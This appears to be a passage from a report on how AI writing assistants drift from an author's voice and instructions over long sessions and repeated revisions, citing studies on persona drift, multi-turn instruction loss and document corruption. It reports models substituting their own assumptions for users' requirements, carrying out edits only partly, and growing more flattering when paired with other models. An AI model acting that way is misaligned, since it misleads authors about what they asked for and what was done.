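Asking a model to write in an author's voice is a little like giving it a persona, and a writing session consists mostly of practical requests, so these results are a bad sign for authors. However, few people talk to an assistant for 100 rounds, and keeping someone's contractions is a much smaller demand than impersonating HAL 9000.

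Decline isn't inevitable either. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated stories. When given a written description of their character, they stayed close to it throughout, averaging between 87 and 96 on a 100-point scale with no typical downward trend. Without one, they had to infer the character from the story so far, and their portrayals drifted from the intended character as the transcript grew. If the same holds for voice, an author is safer writing down a preference such as "till, not until" than trusting the assistant to infer it from a draft.

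### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Authors rarely state everything they want at the start. The campaigner might ask for a letter about the library, then add that the roof really is bad, then that the letter must be under 150 words, and finally that it should ask the council to delay the closure, not cancel it.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and captioning tables. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The models' scores were on average 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a list, the models did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting had lost very little information.

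The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Their best attempts were 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. On captioning, one of the tasks closest to ordinary writing, GPT-4.1's score fell from 54.6 to 28.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.8 to 46.2.

Laban and colleagues also tried restating the instructions, using four of the six tasks:

| How the model got its instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
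|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with everything so far restated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with everything restated once at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating the instructions recovered only part of the loss because the model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation. The models tended to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on that answer even when it was wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected those in between.

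Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies make this worse, because the model can mistake its own assumptions for the user's requirements. In a writing session, the assistant could later treat its own proposal to open the library three days a week as the campaigner's request.

The study is a limited guide to writing because its models date from 2025 or earlier, and its simulated user was set up to supply the next piece of information, not to complain about a bad draft as an author would. But the problem appeared even in two-turn conversations, so authors can't avoid it just by keeping sessions short.

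### The Assistant Axis

The research on models leaving their default character has a different starting point. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the internal activity of three models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. As with embeddings, one can picture this activity as arrows in a space of many dimensions. The researchers used them as follows:

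1. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five versions of the instructions for each role.
2. They kept the answers in which the model really took on the role, and averaged its internal activity to get one arrow per role.
3. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the role arrows from the ordinary one. The result, the Assistant Axis, points from other characters in general towards the default assistant.

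In a two-dimensional space, the default assistant might be at (5, 2) and the average role at (1, 2). The axis from the average role to the default is then (4, 0), so only the first number affects a reply's position along it. A reply at (5, 9) would count as fully in character despite being far from the default in the second dimension. Position on the axis therefore shows how assistant-like the model is but leaves out much else, possibly including much of its prose style.

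To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. In conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models moved far from the default. In coding and writing conversations, they drifted slightly and stayed within the assistant's normal range.

"Drift" may be a misleading word for some of this movement. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The models seem to have been responding largely to what the user had just asked, although that request depended on the earlier conversation.

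A model can change an author's voice even when it stays close to its default character. Requests to edit and refine a text kept the models near that default, while requests for a particular authorial voice, such as making a piece "rougher, more ironic", moved them away from it. The roles nearest the default included reviewer, evaluator and consultant, and those furthest away included bard and bohemian. An assistant that stays near its default while editing the library letter may therefore edit it much as a consultant would. The models in van Nuenen's study made people's stories more formal in a single revision, before any drift could have occurred.

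An author may want the assistant to leave its default character. Lu and colleagues developed a method to prevent this by limiting how far a model's internal activity can move along the axis. The method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measured whether the model could still write in someone else's voice. Holding a model to its default character could make that harder, though nobody seems to have checked.

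### Drift in long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with the sessions professionals now run. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from people working with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and eight were research or manuscript writing.

The researchers copied a session at several points, asked the model in each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A model in its default character usually says it has no preferences, while one that has drifted might name Python and explain why it loves the language. A second model scored each answer from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after filler text of the same length as the session.

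Of 23 models tested on one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. Across all the sessions, drift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly after that. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. Tests in September 2026 found strong drift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

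The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge put the average drift of Claude Sonnet 5 at only 0.165 points, and when the researchers tried five judges, the judges disagreed even about the direction of the drift. They did agree on which models drifted more than others.

Another test is more relevant to authors. It gave the model a new instruction to output a single computer command with no introduction. Four Claude models broke this rule 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after the real session than after filler. Because the instruction was new, it hadn't had time to fade, so the earlier conversation must have affected how the models carried it out. Newer models often followed such rules almost perfectly.

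Ding and colleagues also tested a short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, along with an example of a bare one-line answer. To find out whether the wording mattered, they compared the reminder with placebos that had the same structure but contained an irrelevant instruction, such as converting kilometres to metres.

| What the researchers inserted | Average score out of 3 |
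|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder of the assistant's character | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The reminder raised the score by 1.37 points, while the placebos raised it by 0.36 to 0.62. So between a quarter and nearly half of the benefit might have come from any structured interruption, and the rest from the reminder's content.

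Some of this probably applies to prose. Authors shouldn't assume that an assistant is safe early in a session and unreliable only later. Any test of a reminder on a writing assistant should include a placebo. The reminder wouldn't help the campaigner, because it restores the assistant's manner, not the author's. Telling an assistant that it has no aesthetic preferences might even make its prose blander.

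The compaction result also doesn't apply to a model's default character. That character comes from training, so a summary can't delete it the way it can delete the campaigner's rule about "till".

### What to put in a reminder, and when

A model could be reminded of its instructions at fixed intervals or only when it has visibly drifted. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had lost most of the traits described in the instructions.

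Reminding the model only when it showed signs of drift worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered much more than its timing. A general reminder to stay in character slowed the drift by 22 to 27%, and repeating the full description slowed it by 35 to 38%. A correction that named which behaviours had become too weak or too strong slowed it by 87%. None stopped the drift completely.

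By analogy, "You've changed 'till' to 'until' twice and dropped my contractions in the last paragraph" should work better than "Remember my style." The 87% figure needs some caution because the researchers treated that comparison as exploratory and tested specific corrections only when drift triggered them. The software also removed each reminder after one reply, whereas an author's message stays in the conversation, so its effect might last longer.

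### When models talk to each other

Some writing tools pass a draft between several AI models, such as a writer and a critic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out similar but ended in a region of the embedding space typical of that model, whatever the topic. They call these regions attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into.

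When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. On a scale from 0 (staying put) to 1 (moving all the way to the partner's usual region), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Partners also picked up each other's habits. Models paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, and those paired with GPT-4o mini became more flattering.

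The study had no human participants, so it can't show how strongly an author's prose would influence a model. But it gives a reason to be wary of long exchanges between models about someone's draft, since the models may adopt the style of whichever one is harder to influence.

### The pull of the author's own writing

The same tendency to imitate could help the author, because a longer session can give the assistant more of the author's writing to copy. Language models do pick up the style of the text they are given. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations from films, radio interviews and everyday dialogues. In most cases, the models matched the previous speaker's function words, message length and vocabulary better than randomly chosen replies did, and they often reused more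 of the previous speaker's words than the original reply had.

On most measures, the models' writing also resembled the earlier turns of the person they were replacing more than those of the other speaker, which is encouraging for an author who wants an assistant to continue in their voice. However, models trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, generally adapted less than models without that training, and larger models tended to adapt slightly less than smaller ones. The conversations were short, and the models wrote no more than 40 tokens at a time.

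Other results suggest that the pull is weak in ordinary writing tasks. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models still struggle to imitate everyday authors from a handful of samples. In an experiment by Baumler and colleagues, AI drafts based on one participant's notes were no more alike in style than drafts based on different participants' notes (p = 0.697). Notes contain little style to copy, and nobody had asked the model to copy it, but many authors also start by giving a model notes without asking it to match their style.

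A long session may contain little of the author's own writing. Suppose a campaigner pastes in a 300-word letter and makes 20 requests of 25 words each, and the assistant returns the whole letter every time. The conversation then contains 800 words from the campaigner and 6,000 from the assistant, so the campaigner's share is 12%. The assistant's versions may keep many of the campaigner's sentences, but each rewrite may keep fewer.

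*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a model that stopped following a user's instruction. The user asked for every reply to begin with the letter "r" and stay under 200 words. The model complied in the first turn but not in the fourth, and the paper describes the instruction as progressively buried under thousands of tokens of the model's own replies.

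If the campaigner writes each new paragraph and asks only for comments, most of the prose in the conversation will be theirs, and the assistant's tendency to imitate should help preserve their voice. If they keep asking for full rewrites, the assistant will mostly be imitating its own prose.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have followed an author's voice through a long writing session. The closest example is a manuscript-writing session of 445 user turns in the collection by Ding and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted by 0.37 points during that session, compared with 0.63 in the main coding session. But that figure comes from the model's answers to questions about itself, and the researchers didn't measure whether the manuscript still sounded like its author. Lu and colleagues also ran writing conversations, but their users were simulated and had no voice of their own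 to preserve.

A direct test would need to collect samples of each author's unassisted writing, give the assistant a few rules at the start, and measure how well it keeps to the author's style and follows the rules throughout the session. It would also need to give the assistant the same draft and request in a new conversation for comparison. If the author's voice suffered just as much there, the long conversation would not be the cause.

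## How a text degrades through repeated revision

A text can also degrade when every revision takes place in a new conversation. Each revision starts from the text that the previous one produced, so once the author's phrase has gone, the assistant never sees it again and can't restore it. Suppose the library campaigner pastes one sentence into a new chat four times, asks for a little polish each time, and carries the result forward:

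| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | I can't see how anyone can vote to shut it. |
| First revision | I can't see how anyone could vote to close it. |
| Second revision | It's hard to see how anyone could vote to close it. |
| Third revision | It is hard to see a justification for closing it. |
| Fourth revision | There is not yet a case for closing it. |

Each version is a fair paraphrase of the one before, but the last no longer mentions the campaigner or the people voting, and it no longer uses the blunt word "shut".

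Small changes like these add up because they tend to go the same way, towards the formal and impersonal style that van Nuenen found in single revisions. If an assistant made sentences blunter as often as it made them smoother, later revisions would partly undo earlier ones.

### The DELEGATE-52 benchmark

The best evidence on repeated editing concerns content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits.

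Checking 20 edits in a row would normally require a correct version of the document at every stage. The researchers avoided this by using pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so anything missing or different is an error. Each pair is a round trip, so ten round trips make 20 edits.

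A separate program for each type of document scores the result from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. Laban and colleagues wrote their own programs because general measures of similarity, including embeddings, often gave high scores to documents with serious errors.

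The benchmark covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and fiction. It uses real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. With each document, the model also receives related files it doesn't need, as might happen in an office.

All 19 models lost content. After 20 interactions, the three highest-scoring models were Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.9), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1) and GPT-5.4 (71.5), with an average loss of about 25%. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%.

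Every edit took place in a new session that contained only the current files and one instruction, so neither a long conversation history nor fading instructions can explain these losses. Errors passed from one edit to the next only through the document.

The researchers also varied the conditions. These are the scores for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
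| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the unneeded files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools for handling files and running code | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The two rows on length come from a smaller test with five types of document and no unneeded files, so they can be compared only with each other. In both comparisons, a modest difference after two interactions became much larger after 20. A writer who tries an assistant on one chapter for a few minutes could therefore badly underestimate what it will do to a whole book over several weeks.

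The result for tools is surprising, since a model that can run code could change one line and leave the rest of the file alone. But GPT-5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits and usually wrote out whole files for the others. It had no dedicated tool for replacing a single passage, so the result doesn't show that targeted editing fails.

Prose fared worse than more structured text. Python code was the only field in which most of the models kept at least 98% of the content. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT-5.2, documents that read like ordinary prose lost more than repetitive, highly structured ones (d = −0.26). The effect is fairly small, but it is a bad sign for authors.

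### The shape of the loss

If GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in every round trip, as it did in the first, it would keep 0.943 × 0.943, or 88.9%, after two. After ten round trips, it would keep 0.943 to the power of ten, or about 56%. The actual losses were smaller:

| Interactions | Predicted from the first round trip | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 4 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
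| 20 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 58.7 |

The last score comes from a separate, longer run. The loss clearly slows down, even compared with the prediction, which already allows for there being less content left to lose. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip but only 0.8% of what remained in the tenth. Its score was still falling after 100 interactions.

The loss slowed partly because the edits repeated. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some of the later round trips were repeats. To find out how much this mattered, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat the same round trip ten times, using one set of documents from each of 50 fields. It kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. Repeating an edit seems to do little further damage, perhaps because the edit has already done whatever damage it was going to do. The loss might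 therefore slow less for an author who makes 20 different requests.

The losses are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the document lost at least ten points, and these failures accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss. In the first round trip, 13.9% of its runs had a critical failure. If the risk had stayed the same, 78% of the runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. Later edits may be safer, or the most fragile documents may fail early.

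Few documents lose content gradually, though the averages might suggest that they do. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's runs never had a critical failure, while others lost a large amount of content at once. A manuscript that has survived eight revisions may therefore still lose something important in the ninth.

The type of error also matters. For the weakest models, missing content accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss. For the two Claude models, it accounted for only 22 to 27%, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. An author may notice that a chapter is shorter, but has to read it closely to find an altered date.

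### Criticism of the benchmark

The researchers published a reply to public discussion of the paper. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of how well AI works in practice. It points out that the experiment's simple set of tools doesn't represent the many commercial products that add checks, specialised tools and human oversight.

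This is a reasonable defence of AI products, though it doesn't undermine the findings. An author who reads every version and corrects the errors would keep many of them out of later versions. But the UK writers who approved AI paragraphs about their own opinions edited fewer than a quarter of those paragraphs, so human oversight may catch fewer errors than it should.

The 25% loss is a drop in a score that depends on how the researchers weighted each part of a document, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the words disappeared. The test may also exaggerate the problem for authors, who rarely ask an assistant to make a complicated change and then reverse it. Some of the errors may have come from the reversals, and we can't tell from the scores how many did.

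Another flaw is that incomplete edits probably raised the models' scores. In a sample of about 12,400 edits, the models carried out only part of the instruction 16.7% of the time, and a partial edit is easier to reverse than a complete one.

Newer models probably lose less content. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 interactions, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. But the problem remained in July 2026, when *DocOps* (2026) reported on 210 document-editing tasks for AI agents. Performance fell substantially on tasks that required tracking changes over more steps and preserving the document's structure.

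The most important limitation here is that DELEGATE-52 measures content, not voice. Laban and colleagues left out requests to rewrite the style because such edits have no exact reverse. If an assistant makes the library letter formal and someone then asks for an informal version, the assistant can't tell from the formal text that the original had "Roof's bad, I know". The scoring programs also ignore differences in style, so a document could lose every contraction and still score 100.

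### How small losses of voice add up

The same arithmetic can show what might happen to a marker of voice. Suppose the campaigner writes a long pamphlet about the library with 100 contractions, and each revision keeps 90% of those that remain:

| Revision | Contractions left | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 81 | 10% | 19% |
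| 5 | 59 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 35 | 10% | 65% |

The tenth revision removes only about four contractions, cutting the count from 39 to 35. Someone comparing it with the ninth would see little change, even though nearly two-thirds of the original contractions are gone.

The result depends on the changes going in the same direction. If five of the revisions removed 10% of the contractions and the other five added 10%, the pamphlet would end up with about 95 contractions. An editor who sometimes loosens a stiff sentence therefore does much less damage over ten drafts than one who only tightens, even if both change the same amount each time.

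Comparing each revision with the last version the author approved only partly solves the problem. If the campaigner glances at and approves each of the ten versions, the baseline for comparison changes every time.

The latest version whose claims the author has checked is a safer standard for content. The author's unassisted writing is still the standard for voice, even if their argument has changed since.

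### Studies of repeated rewriting

*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the change happens in the first rewrite, so real losses of style probably don't follow a steady 10% decline.

The researchers had several programs, including an early version of ChatGPT, paraphrase texts three times in a row. The originals came from seven sources: human writers and six language models. A classifier then tried to identify the source of each text. Its average score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was 0.77 out of 1 for the originals. The score dropped to 0.33 after ChatGPT's first paraphrase, 0.31 after the second, and 0.29 after the third. The classifier often attributed the paraphrased texts to ChatGPT. By the researchers' measures, style moved further from the original than content did, and informal writing such as Reddit posts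 was affected more than news articles and scientific abstracts.

The study treated all the human writers as one source, so it can't show whether any individual remained recognisable. The researchers also used an old version of ChatGPT and asked it to paraphrase, which means changing the wording throughout. A light polish would presumably remove less of the writer's voice the first time, leaving more for later revisions to remove.

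In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession. The texts settled into a cycle in which each version resembled the one from two steps earlier.

In one original sentence, the filibuster, a tactic for delaying votes in the US Senate, stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh paraphrase, GPT-4o mini had changed this phrase to "dominating the minority". It changed the verb to "overpowering" in the eighth and back to "dominating" in the ninth, alternating between the two without restoring "steamrolling".

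Wang and colleagues measured the cycle by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one version into another, relative to its length. When models repeatedly polished paragraphs, each version was on average 86% the same as the version two steps earlier. Rewording the request or alternating between four models barely disrupted the cycles, so switching assistants may not help once a text has settled into one.

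Comparing a text only with its previous version made a large loss look small in the contractions example. In a cycle, the same comparison makes the text seem to keep changing when it is alternating between two versions. Only a comparison with the original shows how far the text has moved.

### Telephone games

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next, and it often changes along the way. Several research groups have tried the same thing with language models.

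*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The study tracked length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

To find out whether different texts ended up alike, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

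final value = a + b × initial value

The original differences between texts survive in full if b is 1, and every text ends at the same value if b is 0. The researchers called 1 − b the strength of the attraction, and the texts converge on a ÷ (1 − b). Suppose a is 12 and b is 0.2 for reading difficulty. A text that starts at 8 will end at 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 13.6, and one that starts at 18 will end at 15.6, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to two. With more chains of the same kind, both would approach 15.

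The attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a narrower task preserved more of the differences between authors. Some effects, such as the change in reading difficulty, were tiny after one step but large over the whole chain, so a test of a single revision would have missed them. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. That is an improvement when the text is an insult, but a campaigner who is rightly furious with the council may want a letter to stay rude.

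These models are now old, but *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) found similar convergence with the newer Gemini 3 Flash, using chains of 100 steps, each in a new session. One study started with an invented news story about a city renovating three public libraries. The story contained 26 details, such as names, dates, vote counts and quotations, of which an average of 8.8 (34%) survived to the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text was fairly stable.

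The people, the place and the amount of money tended to survive, but quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared quickly. In the other studies, texts that began very certain or very doubtful ended up moderately confident, and strong emotion faded. Readers found the revised texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

The models in this study were told to pass on "the important parts", so they were summarising rather than editing. The 34% figure therefore has little bearing on requests to correct grammar. It is more relevant to an author who repeatedly asks an assistant to tighten the same piece, since a model might treat a phrase like "Not this year, anyway" as unimportant. It may also apply to very long sessions, in which the software can end up summarising its own summaries.

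Repeated translation carries a similar risk. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), longer chains of translation distorted the text more, and adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. The nurse who writes in her second language might translate an application into her first language to check it, change a sentence and translate it back. If she does this several times, she should translate back only the sentence she changed, so that the rest of the application doesn't pass through the model again.

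## Methods for keeping an author's voice and intent

An author can try to keep their voice and intent by telling the assistant more about how they write, having a model trained on their work, or using software that shows every change. Researchers have tested most of these methods on short texts but almost none over a long session, so an author also needs a routine for catching what the methods miss.

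### Descriptions and samples

The simplest method is to add information to the request. An author might write "keep my voice", describe the voice ("plain, a bit blunt, lots of contractions") or paste in earlier writing. This text becomes part of the context window and doesn't change the model.

In van Nuenen's test, a bare request to keep the author's voice reduced the average shift in style by only about a third. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, tested whether fuller information works better. A model wrote new posts in the style of 50 bloggers, working from neutral summaries of their real posts. In one version, it got only the summary. In two others, it also got either five of the blogger's posts or a model-written style profile based on up to ten posts. In the fourth, it got samples and word statistics, along with posts by three other bloggers as examples of what to avoid.

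Sawant scored the results with the style-embedding model that Baumler and colleagues used in their editing experiment:

| Compared with a blogger's real posts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.76 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.63 |
| Imitation from five samples | 0.51 |
| Imitation from a style profile | 0.50 |
| Imitation from samples, statistics and counterexamples | 0.49 |
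| No information about the blogger | 0.48 |

A random stranger's posts were closer to the blogger's than any of the imitations were. Imitations of the same blogger resembled each other more than imitations of different bloggers did, so the information had some effect, but all the imitations sounded more like the model than like a person.

Sawant also had a second model list each blogger's distinctive traits and check for them. Imitations based on a style profile showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' real posts showed 43%. People don't display all their habits in every post, so an assistant that works through a list of them can produce a caricature.

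Sawant used fairly small models, but larger ones have the same difficulty. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. They chose reviewers with a very consistent style, which should have made the task easier, but most of the models still struggled. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it reused phrases and whole sentences from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. An assistant that did this might copy the library campaigner's phrase "Roof's bad, I know" into the campaigner's next letter, even if that letter was about bus fares.

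How well a model imitates an author also depends on the kind of writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested imitations of 400 everyday writers by models from 2024 and 2025, using programs trained to judge whether two texts had the same author. When the models had five samples of a writer's work, their emails passed as that writer's about 96% of the time, compared with 85% without samples. Blog posts passed only 19% of the time with samples and 9% without. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

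Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text seemed to preserve the author's voice less well than choosing them at random. A program that listed the five most likely authors of each email included the right one 69% of the time when the samples were random, but only 36% of the time when they matched the subject. A separate measure of style barely changed, so the size of the problem is unclear. Still, an author is probably better off pasting in a few varied pieces than a dozen on the same subject.

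### Personalised suggestions

An assistant can also use a writing sample to adjust its suggestions as someone writes. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested this with 176 people, who each wrote three texts of at least 200 words: an email alone, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style coach. Suggestions appeared only on request and were never longer than a sentence.

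Half the participants supplied a sample of their writing. GPT-4o reduced each sample to five characteristics, such as tone and sentence structure, and the software added these to each request for a suggestion.

| Measure | Ordinary suggestions, compared with writing alone | Emma's suggestions, compared with writing alone | Effect of supplying a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the text is one's own (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
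| Quality, as rated by two people and a model (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

The sample restored a little under half of the lost feeling of ownership and had no detectable effect on quality. But people who supplied one also accepted more AI text, so they felt more ownership of the text while writing less of it.

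Zhang and colleagues think people accepted more suggestions because the suggestions fitted their voice. Some of the drafts support this. One person who supplied a formal personal statement got formal suggestions, while people without a sample got stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Some of the stock suggestions also sounded more confident than the writer's own sentences, which changes the stance as well as the voice.

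However, the researchers didn't measure whether the finished texts resembled the participants' unassisted writing. Baumler and colleagues found that people can feel a text represents them even when its style is much closer to the AI's than to their own. Each kind of help also came with a different task, so people may have felt less attached to the proposal simply because it was a proposal. The effect of the sample is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to that group at random.

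Each participant in this study completed one short session, and the imitation studies tested single texts. None of these studies shows whether a sample supplied at the start still helps after 40 exchanges.

### Training a model on an author's work

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of texts. It changes the model itself, so the author's habits no longer depend on anything in the context window. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors:

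1. They bought the author's complete works as ebooks and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn each description back into the author's passage.
4. They gave the trained model a description of a passage they had held back, and it wrote a new version of up to 450 words.

For comparison, 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes wrote their own versions, using the same descriptions, notes on the author's style and 20 excerpts from the author's books. In a separate test covering 50 authors, the researchers gave this material to ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

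The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers then chose between a human and an AI version without knowing which was which. When judging style, they could also see the author's original passage. These are the approximate shares of choices that went to the AI:

| Readers and question | Ordinary models with samples | Models trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
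| Expert writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Experts judging style chose the AI version 74% of the time, as the table shows. The paper's headline figure for this result is an odds ratio of 8.16, which could easily be misread to mean that they chose the AI eight times out of nine. The ratio is the odds of choosing the AI version divided by the odds of choosing the human one.

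A commercial detector flagged 97% of the ordinary models' excerpts as AI writing but only 3% of the trained models'. The comparison with human writers gave the trained models an advantage, though, because they had learned from an author's complete works while the human writers had 20 excerpts. The human writers were also skilled imitators, not the authors themselves.

The median cost was $81 per author. Authors with more text to train on didn't get better imitations, but even the smallest training set came from a professional author's books, so this finding may not apply to someone with only a folder of letters.

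In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says the model still had trouble matching the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. He suggests two reasons. The more likely one seems to be that Tulathimutte's transgressive humour and sharp changes of tone are hard to reproduce. The other, that Tulathimutte has written too few books, is hard to reconcile with the study's finding about the amount of text.

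The researchers tested only short excerpts. Dhillon expects imitation of voice to carry over to longer work, but thinks a novel would need a writer to redirect the model scene by scene. His group is now studying longer prose.

### Why imitating a style doesn't secure intent

A model trained on an author's earlier work learns their style, but not what they want to say in a new piece. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, every request included a detailed description of the content, so the models never had to infer what the author meant.

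Real requests usually contain less. Given the notes "Roof bad, no costing, don't vote to close yet", a model trained on the library campaigner's letters might write:

> Roof's bad, I know. But till the council tells us what it'd cost to fix, I'd sooner the library opened three days a week than shut.

This sounds like the campaigner, but they never proposed shorter hours. A good imitation may also make the mistake harder to catch. The campaigner would probably have reread a sentence that began "A reduced timetable would represent a pragmatic compromise".

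An author's past writing can also contain opinions they no longer hold. If the campaigner now wants the library to move to the old bank, a model trained on letters against the move could repeat those arguments. Whichever method they use for voice, the author has to supply their current intent separately. Even reranking, which chooses the version that distorts the author's stance least, relies on reasons the author has listed.

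### Whether training reduces drift

Training might make a voice last longer in a conversation, because a model can't lose it the way it loses an instruction. Merrill and Srivastava (2025) tested something similar with simulated public meetings in *Point of Order*. They trained three models on transcripts from an appeals court, a school board and a district council to speak as particular participants. They compared these with untrained versions that had only instructions, including a profile of each person and examples of their speech.

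A separate program guessed which participant each simulated line was supposed to come from. Merrill and Srivastava measured drift by comparing its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting:

| Model | Instructions only | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | −18 points | −5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | −10 points | +10 points |
| Llama 3.1 | −4 points | −9 points |

The speakers played by trained versions of GPT-OSS and Qwen became no harder to recognise, or only slightly harder, as the meeting went on. Llama drifted little to begin with, and training didn't reduce that drift. A second measure tested whether each line could plausibly have come from the right person. It showed no clear advantage for training, and many margins of error were about as large as the differences. The overall accuracy figures are more convincing evidence for training. The program identified the intended speaker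 for 23 to 31% of the trained models' lines, compared with 15 to 20% of lines from the other models.

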